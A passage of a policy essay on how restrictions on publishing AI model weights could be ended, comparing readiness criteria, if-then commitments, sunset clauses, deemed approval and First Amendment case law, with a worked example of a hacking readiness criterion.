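Project Zero shortens the wait before disclosing a vulnerability as AI becomes more capable, whereas a readiness condition whose requirements keep rising would lengthen the wait. The team's reasoning is that secrecy does less good when attackers will soon discover the vulnerability anyway. The same reasoning applies to model weights only when another developer is close to matching the model.

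The comparison fails in several other ways. Neither published details of a flaw nor published weights can be recalled, but the details lose most of their danger once users install the fix. No update protects people against everything a capable model might help with. Project Zero says that it usually publishes only one part of what an attacker needs, and that an attacker able to supply the rest could probably have managed without it, whereas published weights may be the whole tool. If a vendor misses the deadline, a fix usually follows soon, but defences against a pandemic weapon could take years.

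The deadline also puts pressure on a specific company. Apple or Microsoft can repair its own software, and customers will know whom to blame if it doesn't. A model's release date would have to put pressure on thousands of hospitals, utilities and DNA suppliers, which might not even know the date.

### What ended the waits and what didn't

| Case | What had to be ready | Deadline | If nobody acted | Who could end the wait | Result |
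|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling | Knowledge of stocks, then a catch procedure, then inspections | Review by 1990 | Ban continued | Three-quarters of the votes | Ban still in force |
| GM crops | Labelling and tracing rules | None | No approvals | A majority of governments, or the Commission | Approvals resumed in 2004 |
| Seabed mining | Mining regulations | July 2023 | Council had to take up any application | The Council, if a sponsor applied | No mining code by early 2026 |
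| Software flaws | A fix | 90 days | Details became public | Project Zero alone | About 97% fixed in time |

A deadline was neither necessary nor sufficient for finishing. The whaling nations and the seabed Council both missed theirs, and the EU finished without one. Project Zero's deadline worked because missing it led to publication, and because the team could publish without asking anyone. Nauru also had a default in its favor, but that default could take effect only through a 36-member Council in which many members wanted no mining at all.

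Needing agreement from many decision-makers made existing rules hard to change. At first this favoured the whalers, because after a UN conference called for a ten-year halt in 1972, it took another decade to get three-quarters of the Commission to support one. The same voting rule has protected the ban ever since. An international body that had to approve each open release would therefore tend to keep weights private, but it would struggle to stop releases if they were allowed until it objected. With a single decision-maker, the outcome depends on what that person or company wants. Project Zero wanted to publish, and it has no product to sell that benefits from keeping flaws secret. A developer that earns money from a closed model may be just as free to decide but much less willing to release its weights.

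In two of the cases, one party went elsewhere and everyone else kept waiting. The whaling ban stayed in place after Japan left, and the seabed Council's members were no closer to a mining code after The Metals Company turned to the US government. GM growers had never depended on European fields. With model weights, a single developer that broke a shared hold and released its model would end the wait for everyone, so the hold would be much more fragile than any of these arrangements.

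How concrete the condition was also seems to have mattered. The EU wait ended when lawmakers passed particular rules, and a flaw stays open until somebody ships a particular fix. The whalers needed agreement on what counted as adequate supervision, from governments that disagreed about whether to hunt whales at all. But meeting the EU's concrete condition didn't satisfy everyone who had asked for it. France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, four of the five governments that had demanded labelling rules, still did not want GM crops in their fields after those rules took effect. Their demand had been sincere, but they had other objections, and the rules settled only who could sell GM food and with what label.

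## Can the criteria for readiness be agreed in advance?

Agreeing on criteria in advance could prevent disputes like the one over GM crops, in which governments got the rules they had asked for and still objected. Anyone with the power to block a release would have to write down what would satisfy them before knowing which model would meet the test or who would gain. Drug trial researchers name the outcome they will measure before they see any results for much the same reason.

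Agreeing on criteria in advance works only if the criteria are too clear to reinterpret later and cover people's real objections. Whoever writes them also has to predict what future models will be able to do, and will sometimes be wrong.

### If-then commitments

The best-known attempt to set AI rules in advance is the if-then commitment. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place and will delay using or developing the model until they are. Karnofsky calls X a tripwire.

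His main example concerns biological and chemical weapons. He imagines an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting that advice, and must store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to reach them. If the developer can't do both, it shouldn't offer the model or even keep it.

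People who disagree about the danger can still agree on a rule that requires safeguards once a model reaches a given capability. Someone who expects the capability soon expects the safeguards soon, while a sceptic expects the rule to require only some testing. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) describes six capabilities that might warrant such a rule.

For open models, Karnofsky suggests a shorter rule, that a developer may not publish the weights of a model that crosses the tripwire. The rule includes no condition under which the developer could later release them. A closed developer can lift its restriction by building the safeguards, but an open developer mostly can't, because users can undo them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) concludes that developers can only hope to make undoing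 them onerous. Karnofsky is cautious about the open-weight rule because he thinks some risks may justify stricter handling of closed models without justifying the loss of an open one.

Any condition for lifting the restriction on open models would have to depend largely on the outside world. Karnofsky hints at one in his appendix, where he notes that tight enough control of materials such as synthetic DNA could make a weapon infeasible even for someone with expert advice. Adding a standard for DNA screening to his tripwire would turn it into a readiness condition, though he doesn't do this himself.

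The companies whose policies matter most here do not set criteria for publishing weights either. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts 11 companies that adopted frameworks similar to the one Anthropic first published in 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, pairs four dangerous capabilities with safeguards such as filters, access controls and protection against theft. It contains no criteria for publishing weights and covers them only as something to protect.

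One of Anthropic's standards could in principle take account of society's defences. For models that can help with known kinds of weapon, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Universal DNA screening would strengthen that argument whatever the model could do. But the measures Anthropic lists as likely to be necessary all concern the model, its users or the security of the weights. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic also promises to send policymakers recommendations on early detection and response, but it doesn't say that better detection would change how it handles a model.

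OpenAI's 2025 framework, which the company was still rewriting in August 2026, likewise does not specify how strong outside defences must be before OpenAI could publish a model with High capability. Concordia AI and Z.AI do consider society's resilience, but do not specify how much is needed. A developer with a dangerous model can therefore find detailed instructions for guarding the weights, but almost none on when it could stop guarding them.

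Transformer quotes a group of AI researchers who want a blueprint that matches "different conditions that may arise in society" with policy responses. Their examples of conditions are specific model capabilities and demonstrated harms, which would normally lead to more restrictions. A readiness criterion would add specific defences to the list of conditions, and the response to those would be a looser rule.

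### Criteria that nobody can measure

A criterion is measurable if two people who disagree about whether to publish a model would still agree, given the same data, on whether the criterion has been met. "Suppliers catch 90% of dangerous sequences in realistic tests" nearly meets this standard. "Broad consensus" does not, yet two prominent calls for restraint rely on it.

In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit on human gene editing said it would be irresponsible to use heritable edits to embryos, eggs or sperm in patients until two conditions were met. Researchers had to resolve the questions of safety and effectiveness, and there had to be "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. Researchers can measure many aspects of safety, such as the number of unintended changes to the DNA. The organisers didn't say how anyone would recognise a consensus,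 or which society they meant.

In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies, one of the summit's sponsors, concluded that trials might be acceptable for serious inherited diseases under strict conditions. It wanted continuing public discussion but did not require consensus, and critics accused it of abandoning the 2015 position. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, although there was still no such consensus.

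In March 2019 a group of scientists and ethicists called in the journal *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable genome editing. Jennifer Doudna, who helped to invent the editing tool CRISPR, preferred strict regulation because she thought a moratorium had no fixed length and offered no path to responsible use. The group's proposal already addressed part of her objection by suggesting a fixed first period of perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries and judged that its own public broadly agreed. The proposal left the decision to each government but did not specify how much public agreement was enough. At the third international summit on human genome editing in 2023, the organisers again called heritable editing unacceptable for the time being.

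The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, has a similar form. It calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. Critics objected that nobody could show such a system to be safe without building something close to it, so the condition might amount to a permanent ban. They also asked who would declare a consensus.

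Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said when it came out that it was not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. He is right that the demand could be met, but this may make little difference if nobody can tell when it has been. On public support, the institute pointed to its own survey, in which 64% of American adults said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or should never build it. That condition is partly measurable, since a later survey could show the opposite, but the institute didn't say what percentage would be enough.

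Scientific consensus is hard to reach even on narrower questions. Özcan and colleagues compare two 2025 reports on AI and biological weapons, one from the US National Academies and one from the research organisation RAND. Both found that AI could not yet create a biological threat on its own. But the Academies focused on specialised design tools and treated general models as a possible future concern, while RAND examined general models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert level. A reviewer's view of how urgent the matter was could therefore depend on which report they used.

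Supporters of these statements can reply that some decisions belong to the public, and that reducing them to a percentage would hand them to whoever designs the test. This is a good reason to involve the public, but doing so doesn't require a vague standard. A law could require a vote in parliament, or a two-thirds majority of a named scientific panel on a question written beforehand. Such a procedure may still never lead to approval, as the whaling commission's three-quarters rule shows, but everyone can tell whether approval has been given.

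### A readiness criterion for hacking

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model with what OpenAI calls High hacking ability. Roughly, such a model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended systems, or find and exploit flaws that matter in practice. High covers a wide range, from GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 to anything just short of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical. A criterion for the whole range would in effect keep changing, so the example criterion here covers only models that do no better than GPT-5.3-Codex on a fixed set of tests. Its targets are illustrative.

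| Part | What the criterion specifies |
|---|---|
| Capability level | High in hacking, but no better than GPT-5.3-Codex on the fixed tests |
| Indicator | Share of listed flaws that American hospitals and larger water utilities fix within 14 days, on systems connected to the internet |
| Data source | The catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, publishes, and CISA's scans of those systems |
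| Target | At least 95% in two consecutive quarters |
| Measuring body | CISA collects the data, and Congress's audit office checks a sample |
| Revision rule | An outside panel may change the criterion once a year, and changes apply only to models that developers submit afterwards |

The indicator is sensible because a model at this level makes known flaws faster and cheaper to exploit, so it matters how quickly owners fix them. People who disagree about publishing the weights could agree from the same figures on whether 95% had been reached. The criterion could still fail in several ways.

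Owners might game the target, because CISA's scans are voluntary and a utility that is behind on repairs can decline them. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 organisations accept scans and fix 96% of their flaws in time, while the others fix 50%. CISA would report 96%, above the target, but the true figure would be about 78%. The panel could count every unscanned organisation as fixing nothing, which would lower the reported figure to about 58% and give the government a reason to make scans compulsory. But if 1,000 utilities kept refusing, the target could not be met even if every other organisation fixed all its flaws in time.

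The criterion might also miss an ability that nobody foresaw. The catalogue lists only flaws that somebody has already exploited, so it can't show how well hospitals would cope with a model that finds new ones. Repairing flaws also doesn't stop an attacker who tricks an employee into giving up a password. The fixed tests have the same weakness, because a model could score no better than GPT-5.3-Codex on them but be much better at something they don't cover.

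The data might come too late. If CISA needs two months to publish each quarter's figures, the oldest results will be eight months old when the panel sees that defenders have met the target twice. That is longer than the UK institute's estimate of the follower lag in hacking, so a developer abroad could publish an equally capable model before the panel confirms the result. Even 14 days may be far too slow, given how quickly GLM-5.3 turned Firefox's fixes into attacks.

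Finally, defenders might meet the target and still be exposed. If each of the 10,000 organisations has one listed flaw, a 95% success rate leaves 500 of them vulnerable. A human criminal might never find those 500, but a model that automates attacks could try every one.

Testers could check readiness more directly by using the withheld model to attack realistic copies of the systems at randomly chosen hospitals and utilities. Karnofsky describes a similar tradeoff in measuring dangerous abilities, where realistic experiments are slow and expensive, while simple question-and-answer tests are quick but reveal less. Direct tests of readiness also need large samples. If testers fail to break into any of 100 systems, they can be 95% confident only that no more than about 3% are vulnerable, which could still mean 300 of the 10,000. To be equally confident that fewer than 1% are vulnerable, they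 would have to test about 300 systems without breaking into any.

A sensible design might track repairs every quarter and pay for the attack tests only once repairs reached the target. That would catch some of these failures, but the added condition would probably lengthen the wait. Part of the problem may be that much hacking is poorly suited to criteria set in advance. Karnofsky warns that if-then commitments suit a few large disasters better than harm that builds up over many small incidents, which he thinks governments and companies may handle best by noticing and reacting. Much ordinary hacking causes harm in this gradual way, so a hacking criterion should probably concentrate on attacks that could shut down hospitals or water supplies.

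### Who may change a criterion

Anthropic's published list of changes to its policy shows how quickly criteria can become outdated. The policy has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust that appoints some of the directors. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect.

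With some of the changes, Anthropic conceded that it couldn't specify its criteria in advance. In October 2024 it stopped requiring tests chosen beforehand and instead asked its staff to make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that fixed tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger justified, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them ahead of time. In its current policy, Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which tests or safeguards will be necessary.

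Numerical criteria did not always help either. Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research depends partly on whether progress is twice as fast as the company would expect without much help from AI. In July 2026 it had to clarify that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing. It admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". A readiness criterion such as "defences are improving faster than attacks" could be similarly difficult to apply.

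On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed its stricter security standard so that it no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated employees acting on their own. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it used that standard. The company reasoned that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the model's safeguards, and that theft by a few employees would add little. That is plausible, but outsiders had good reason to ask whether the company would have reached the same conclusion without a model ready for release.

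If changes to the standard had applied only to later models, Anthropic would have had to meet the older standard for Opus 4 or wait. Applied to a readiness condition, this rule would mainly protect developers who want to publish, because a reviewer couldn't raise the standard for a model that was about to meet it. It would also stop a developer or a friendly government from lowering the standard at the last minute.

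Anthropic says it will try not to make its safety goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. Reviewers of open weights also need to promise not to make a criterion more demanding simply because defenders have met it. To make that promise checkable, they could be required to publish the evidence for any change, show that this evidence was unavailable when they set the criterion, and state the new target in as much detail as the old one.

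The body that changes the criterion should also have little to gain from the result. Özcan and colleagues point to the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which regularly assesses how advances in chemistry could affect compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. A similar board could advise on whether a hacking criterion still made sense, and a separate body could decide how to respond. This split makes it harder to change the criterion quietly, but it also adds another group that has to act before a waiting model can be released.

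### Commitment and learning

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, pressed for the 2026 rewrite of the policy and came to see the earlier strategy of specific commitments as a mistake. Anthropic (2026) said the new version drew on more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings.

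Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic gave up too much. In a companion post on the details of the new policy, he complains that the company now promises to make a good argument for each release and also decides what counts as a good argument. He accepts that nobody can know all the red lines yet, but finds it a bad sign that Anthropic can't name any. GovAI is more sympathetic. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow, though it worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

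Both views have some merit, because a rigid rule can distort judgement too. If a company must stop work whenever its model crosses a threshold, its staff have a strong reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. Similarly, a reviewer who must approve a release at 95% might find reasons to count only 94%.

Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that new evidence justifies a stricter criterion, and a separate 30% chance that someone tightens it without good reason. If reviewers can change the criterion for a waiting model whenever they like, the criterion has about an 18% chance (0.56³) of staying the same for three years. If they can never change it, the developer knows what to expect, but there is a 49% chance that new evidence will show the criterion to be too weak within three years. A perfect rule would allow only the justified changes, and the criterion would then have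 a 51% chance of staying the same for three years.

Any real rule will sometimes allow dangerous releases and sometimes block safe ones, and which mistake matters more depends on the danger. It seems reasonable to apply changes to the hacking criterion only to later models. If a published model turns out to be somewhat more useful to attackers than the panel expected, defenders can still repair their systems, though some people will be harmed in the meantime.

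The same rule would be reckless for pandemic weapons. If testers discovered during the wait that a model could help design a new pathogen, nobody should have to release it because an old criterion covered only known ones. The rule would need an exception, and people who want to delay release forever would try to use it. One way to limit the abuse is to require whoever invokes the exception to name the new ability, publish as much of the evidence as they safely can, and propose a new criterion with its own indicator and target within a few months. The developer would still have to wait, but it would know which criterion the model had to meet.

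## Should a restriction on release expire on a set date?

A precise criterion can still leave weights private forever if defenders never meet it, or if they do and nobody announces it. An expiry date helps with both problems because the restriction ends unless somebody renews it. How well this works depends on who has to renew it and how easily they can do so.

### Four ways to end a wait

A sunset clause sets an end date for a restriction. Suppose a government bans a developer for 12 months from publishing a model that can break into hospital networks. Officials can review the evidence and renew the ban before it ends. If they do nothing, the developer may publish the model.

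Under deemed approval, the authority has a deadline, perhaps 60 days, to answer a developer's application to publish, and silence counts as permission. Similarly, a company that wants to start testing a new drug on people in the United States sends its plans to the Food and Drug Administration and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. Selling a drug requires the agency's explicit approval, so the drug stays off the market if the agency misses its target date.

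Deemed approval, which approves an application automatically if the reviewer misses the deadline, protects a developer from a reviewer who never replies, but not from one who refuses every time just before the deadline. Reviewers can also extend the review period by calling an application incomplete and starting the count again.

With a fixed delay, a developer sells access to a closed model for a set time and then publishes the weights, whatever the state of society's defences. Some software companies do something similar with code. Under the Business Source License, which the database company MariaDB created, anyone can read a program's code immediately but may need permission for some commercial uses. Those limits end automatically after at most four years, and nobody has to do anything on the date because the code is already public. Weights on a company's servers still have to be uploaded,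 and a developer can easily miss the date, as Elon Musk did with Grok 3. A developer could leave a copy with a trustee who would publish it on the date, but that copy could also be stolen.

The last design requires the authority to publish its reasons each time it extends a restriction. If the restriction ends when the authority misses the date, this is a stricter sunset clause. If missing the date has no consequence, the requirement is weak, like the 2025 order on DNA screening, whose deadline officials missed by 15 months.

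| Design | Who must act to keep the weights private | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The authority, by renewing in time | The restriction ends and the developer may publish |
| Deemed approval | The authority, by refusing in time | The developer gets permission, if it has applied |
| Fixed delay | The developer, by breaking its promise | The weights stay private unless a trustee holds a copy |
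| Duty to renew with reasons | The authority, by publishing its reasons | Depends on the consequence of missing the date |

Ending a restriction only gives the developer permission to publish. A company that earns more by keeping its model closed can still withhold the weights under a sunset clause or deemed approval, so critics who want the weights released also need a rule that requires publication.

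Few people have proposed any of these designs for model weights. Most proposals focus on how a restriction starts. NTIA, for instance, wanted the government to define which models should be tested before developers widely release the weights. One exception is Commey's policy, which gives defenders early access and sets a fixed date for publication.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reviews a proposed framework that comes close to deemed approval. Developers would have to let CAISI evaluate a model before release, but CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute points out that the requirement would therefore bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. If, for example, CAISI could finish 10 evaluations a year and developers submitted 15 models,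 five would be released without an evaluation. The public would lose information about those five models, but CAISI could not have blocked them anyway. If an authority could refuse release, a missed deadline could let out a model that it would have blocked.

The Trump administration's voluntary review scheme for closed models also has a fixed period. Park's *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review* describes 30 days of early access for cybersecurity testing. Officials are wary of anything more formal. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in August 2026 that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through its process, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

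### The Manhattan Institute's bargain

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 memo from the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, contains the most developed proposal for regular open releases. It starts from a request by the leading American AI companies, which have asked Congress for a safe harbour, a legal protection for companies that follow set rules. The companies want to cooperate against Chinese theft and distillation of their models, but they worry that antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, could make this risky.

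In their memo, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose granting the request if any company that claims the protection commits to releasing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once those models have passed independent risk evaluations. The Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo*, a newsletter announcing the proposal, says companies would be "obligated" to do so.

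Their main concern is competition with China. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, against 36.5% for American ones. They think developers choose Chinese models partly because American companies release weights irregularly, so nobody can plan around the next release. The leading companies keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation. A schedule would let start-ups and universities plan ahead, and competition between the firms hosting the models would push prices towards the cost of computing.

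The released models would have to be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the companies' intellectual property. Gupta and his colleagues think some models can meet all three requirements but admit the range of such models is narrow.

The evaluation step could bring back the indefinite veto, because a model that hasn't passed stays private even after the scheduled date. This veto would be weaker than a readiness condition, since the evaluation concerns the company's own model and not the state of hospitals or DNA suppliers. The company could remove the dangerous ability, or keep to the schedule by releasing a less capable model, so a failed evaluation would not necessarily block its next model.

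The veto becomes indefinite if no model can be both strong enough and safe enough. Suppose evaluators pass only models that score below 50 on a test of hacking ability. If the best Chinese open model scores 44 and improves by 2 points a month, any American model that matches it will fail within three months. Evaluators could avoid this by judging marginal risk, which would raise the limit as public models improved, but then small increases in risk would add up, as they could have with gpt-oss. A company could also publish a model that is good at ordinary programming and poor at attacks. Kimi K3 suggests that a model can be much better at one than the other.

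A company that gets antitrust protection in exchange for publishing its model weights might be content to fail the evaluations required for release. If it kept the protection while evaluators rejected one model after another, it would get what it wanted and keep its customers too. To prevent this, the protection could lapse after, say, a year without a release, and an evaluator's failure to respond within 60 days could count as a pass. The evaluators would also have to fix their standard when the company joined, since otherwise they could make it lose the protection by raising the standard later.

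The bargain also depends on companies needing the protection. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former antitrust officials doubt they do. Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission chair, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law already allows legitimate cooperation on safety and security. If he is right, few companies would give up weights for permission they already have. But existing guidance is clearer about sharing technical information on threats than about coordinating release dates, so companies that want to coordinate them might still value the exemption.

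### What American courts ask of a censor

American courts have more experience with rules that require people to get an official's approval before they publish something. Lawyers call such a rule a prior restraint, and judges are suspicious of it because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech.

In the early 1960s, Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman, who managed a cinema in Baltimore, showed one without submitting it, and the state convicted him even though it admitted that the board would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It held that a censor must either license a film or go to court within a brief period that the law fixes in advance. The court must then decide promptly, and the censor has to prove that the Constitution doesn't protect the film.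 Maryland's law set no time limit for the board. In the one reported case that showed how long an appeal took, the distributor waited four months for a first court decision and six for final success.

The court has sometimes set time limits itself. In 1971 it read them into a law that let customs officers seize obscene imports, giving the officers 14 days to go to court and the judge another 60 to decide.

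*FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990) is a closer parallel to readiness conditions. Dallas required sex shops and adult cinemas to get a licence. The police chief had 30 days to issue one, but only after health, fire and building officials had approved the premises, and those officials had no deadline. The Supreme Court found that this did not effectively limit the wait. Under a readiness condition, hospitals and utilities are in the inspectors' position, so a 60-day limit on the reviewer's decision would achieve little if it started only when they had finished their work. The Manhattan Institute's schedule would have the same weakness if evaluators could take as long as they liked.

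Six justices agreed that Dallas had to decide on licenses within a firm time limit and allow prompt court review. Three of them thought the city did not also have to go to court itself and prove its case, because it was licensing businesses rather than censoring particular works.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, brought the case that extended this reasoning to software. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle. American export rules treated encryption much like weapons, so he needed a licence to publish the program or his paper about it, and the State Department refused. He sued and won in a federal district court. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court also ruled for him, holding that his source code was speech and that the rules failed the *Freedman* requirements. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who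 had no deadline, and applicants had no real chance of court review. The only test for a licence, whether an export was consistent with national security and foreign policy, was also vague.

The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case with a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. Before they could decide, the government loosened its rules and let Bernstein post his code. In 2003 a judge dismissed what remained of his challenge. Other courts still cite the withdrawn opinion, but they don't have to follow it.

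### Are weights speech?

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that *Bernstein* doesn't help anyone who wants to publish weights. He points out that the Ninth Circuit protected source code because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another, and expressly left out object code, the ones and zeros that only a computer reads. A model's weights are billions of numbers that even an expert cannot read, and their main use is to make a computer do something.

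Rozenshtein also rejects the argument that weights are speech because people can learn from them. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who noted that the best way to explain how a padlock works is to hand someone one. If that made the padlock speech, almost everything would be speech. Rozenshtein does allow that a ban might violate people's rights if it stopped them from using models at all, although most users reach models through online services and don't need the weights. He also accepts that publishing weights as a protest against regulation would express a message, but he thinks the government could probably still stop it.

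Alex Mark, then a fellow at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take a similar view of weights in *Governing AI R&D* (2025). They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights. They still advise lawmakers to assume strong protection, because a court could overturn a badly designed law years after it passed.

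Mark and Scher expect a licensing system to survive in court if it has clear standards, quick decisions, court review and a burden of proof on the government. An outright ban would be harder to defend. A readiness condition that no developer could ever satisfy looks more like a ban than a licence, so a sunset clause might help the developer and also help the government in court. Mark and Scher think these safeguards would be unnecessary if a court found the rules neutral about the content of a model's output. Their example is a 2002 Supreme Court case about permits for large events in Chicago's parks, though the Court still required clear standards there, and the city had to answer within 28 days.

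Mark and Scher also see obstacles outside free speech law. Congress would probably have to pass a new law before an agency could license models, and ordinary rule-making may be too slow for AI. The law should also say exactly when a developer becomes entitled to a licence. Deemed approval would settle this, since the entitlement would begin the day after the deadline. Mark (2025) calls the paper a starting point in a summary titled *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*.

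Some lawyers would give models much more protection. A Lawfare article argues that language models are "pure speech" and that any law restricting them should face the strictest test. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, bases protection for what models write partly on Americans' right to receive information. That argument doesn't settle whether weights are protected, because people can receive a model's output without having the weights. The opposing Lawfare article, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, still accepts that weights may have some First Amendment dimension.

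In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless. This seems sensible even for someone who agrees with Rozenshtein, because fixed periods, prompt review and a burden of proof are useful against indefinite deferral whether or not the Constitution requires them. However, the First Amendment restrains only governments, so it does not require a company that withholds its own weights to give anyone a hearing.

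Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in autumn 2026, already has part of this structure. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could try to block a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Society's defences would matter indirectly. If every DNA supplier screened its orders, for example, the department would find it harder to show such a risk from a virus-making model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, calls the terms unacceptable, partly because the bill would override state laws without setting a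 very strong federal standard.

Placing the burden of proof on the government matters most when evidence is thin. Özcan and colleagues would place it on the developer, opening models only when credible evidence shows that people can effectively mitigate the risks. In the earlier example, publishing a model with a 30% chance of being dangerous does more harm than good on average, but a judge who asked whether the model was more likely than not to be dangerous would still allow its release. Requiring the government to prove that the expected harm exceeded the expected benefit would avoid this result, though judges would find that harder to assess.

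Courts have occasionally accepted a prior restraint for extreme dangers. In 1979 a federal judge barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article that supposedly explained how a hydrogen bomb works. About six months later, a newspaper outside the case published similar information, and the government dropped the case. A hold on weights could end the same way if a developer abroad released a similar model.

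### Lapses, routine renewals and waiting

A restriction can expire while hospitals are still unprotected. The developer doesn't have to publish then, but a company that would bear only a small part of any harm might do so. A legislature can usually fix a mistaken lapse by passing the law again, but a developer could publish a model's weights during a lapse of even one day, and nobody could recall them afterward.

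A restriction with an expiry date could easily be extended or made permanent, as the USA PATRIOT Act shows. Congress passed the act weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept an end date for the other two, which let investigators demand business records and follow suspects who changed phones, and for a related power from 2004. Between 2005 and 2019 Congress postponed the expiry dates nine times, once by only five weeks.

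Renewal was therefore fairly routine, but the expiry dates gave critics some leverage. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using the business records power to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress couldn't agree on a renewal before the powers expired on 1 June 2015, and the law that restored them a day later ended the bulk collection. The powers lapsed again in March 2020. The House and Senate passed different versions of a renewal, President Trump threatened a veto, and Congress apparently never revived the powers, although investigators could still use them in cases that began before the lapse.

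The final lapse happened because of a political quarrel, not because the powers had been found unnecessary. A restriction on releasing weights could end the same way if it had a sunset clause, because the House, the Senate or the president could each refuse to renew it. Without the clause, any of them could keep the restriction in place by refusing to repeal it. Whether to include the clause depends partly on which deadlock is less dangerous, and that depends on what the model can do.

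A known date also encourages some people to wait. Criminals can plan for the release, although they can also plan for a similar model from abroad if they expect one. A developer that will get permission in 12 months anyway has little reason to help utilities repair their systems, whereas a readiness condition makes its release depend on those repairs. Officials who don't want to sign an approval can let the period run out and avoid some of the blame.

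A fixed date may give defenders a better incentive to prepare. A utility that fears the model can postpone its release under a readiness condition by not fixing anything. With a fixed date, it will face the model whether or not it has prepared, the same pressure Project Zero puts on software vendors.

Deadlines can also hurry reviewers into bad decisions. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the last two months before the FDA's deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA staff disputed the analysis. If the effect is real, an agency reviewing model weights would need enough time and staff to finish well before its deadline.

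### One combined rule

These designs cover one another's gaps fairly well. Deemed approval addresses reviewers who never answer, a sunset clause addresses refusals that nobody revisits, and court review addresses renewals that have become a habit. A U.S. rule could combine them as follows, with illustrative time periods.

1. A developer that wants to publish a model above a set capability threshold applies to a federal reviewer. It includes tests of what the model can do after someone has tried to remove its safeguards.
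2. The reviewer has 60 days to answer. Silence counts as approval.
3. A refusal must name the dangerous ability, the defence that isn't ready and a measurable target for that defence. It lasts 12 months, and the reviewer can't change the target for that model unless testers find a new dangerous ability and a court agrees.
4. The hold ends early if defenders meet the target, or if someone else publishes weights that are equally capable of the named harm.
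5. To extend the hold by a year, the government must apply to a federal court 60 days before it expires and publish its reasons. It must prove that the target is unmet and that publication would do more harm than good on average. The court decides before the hold expires.
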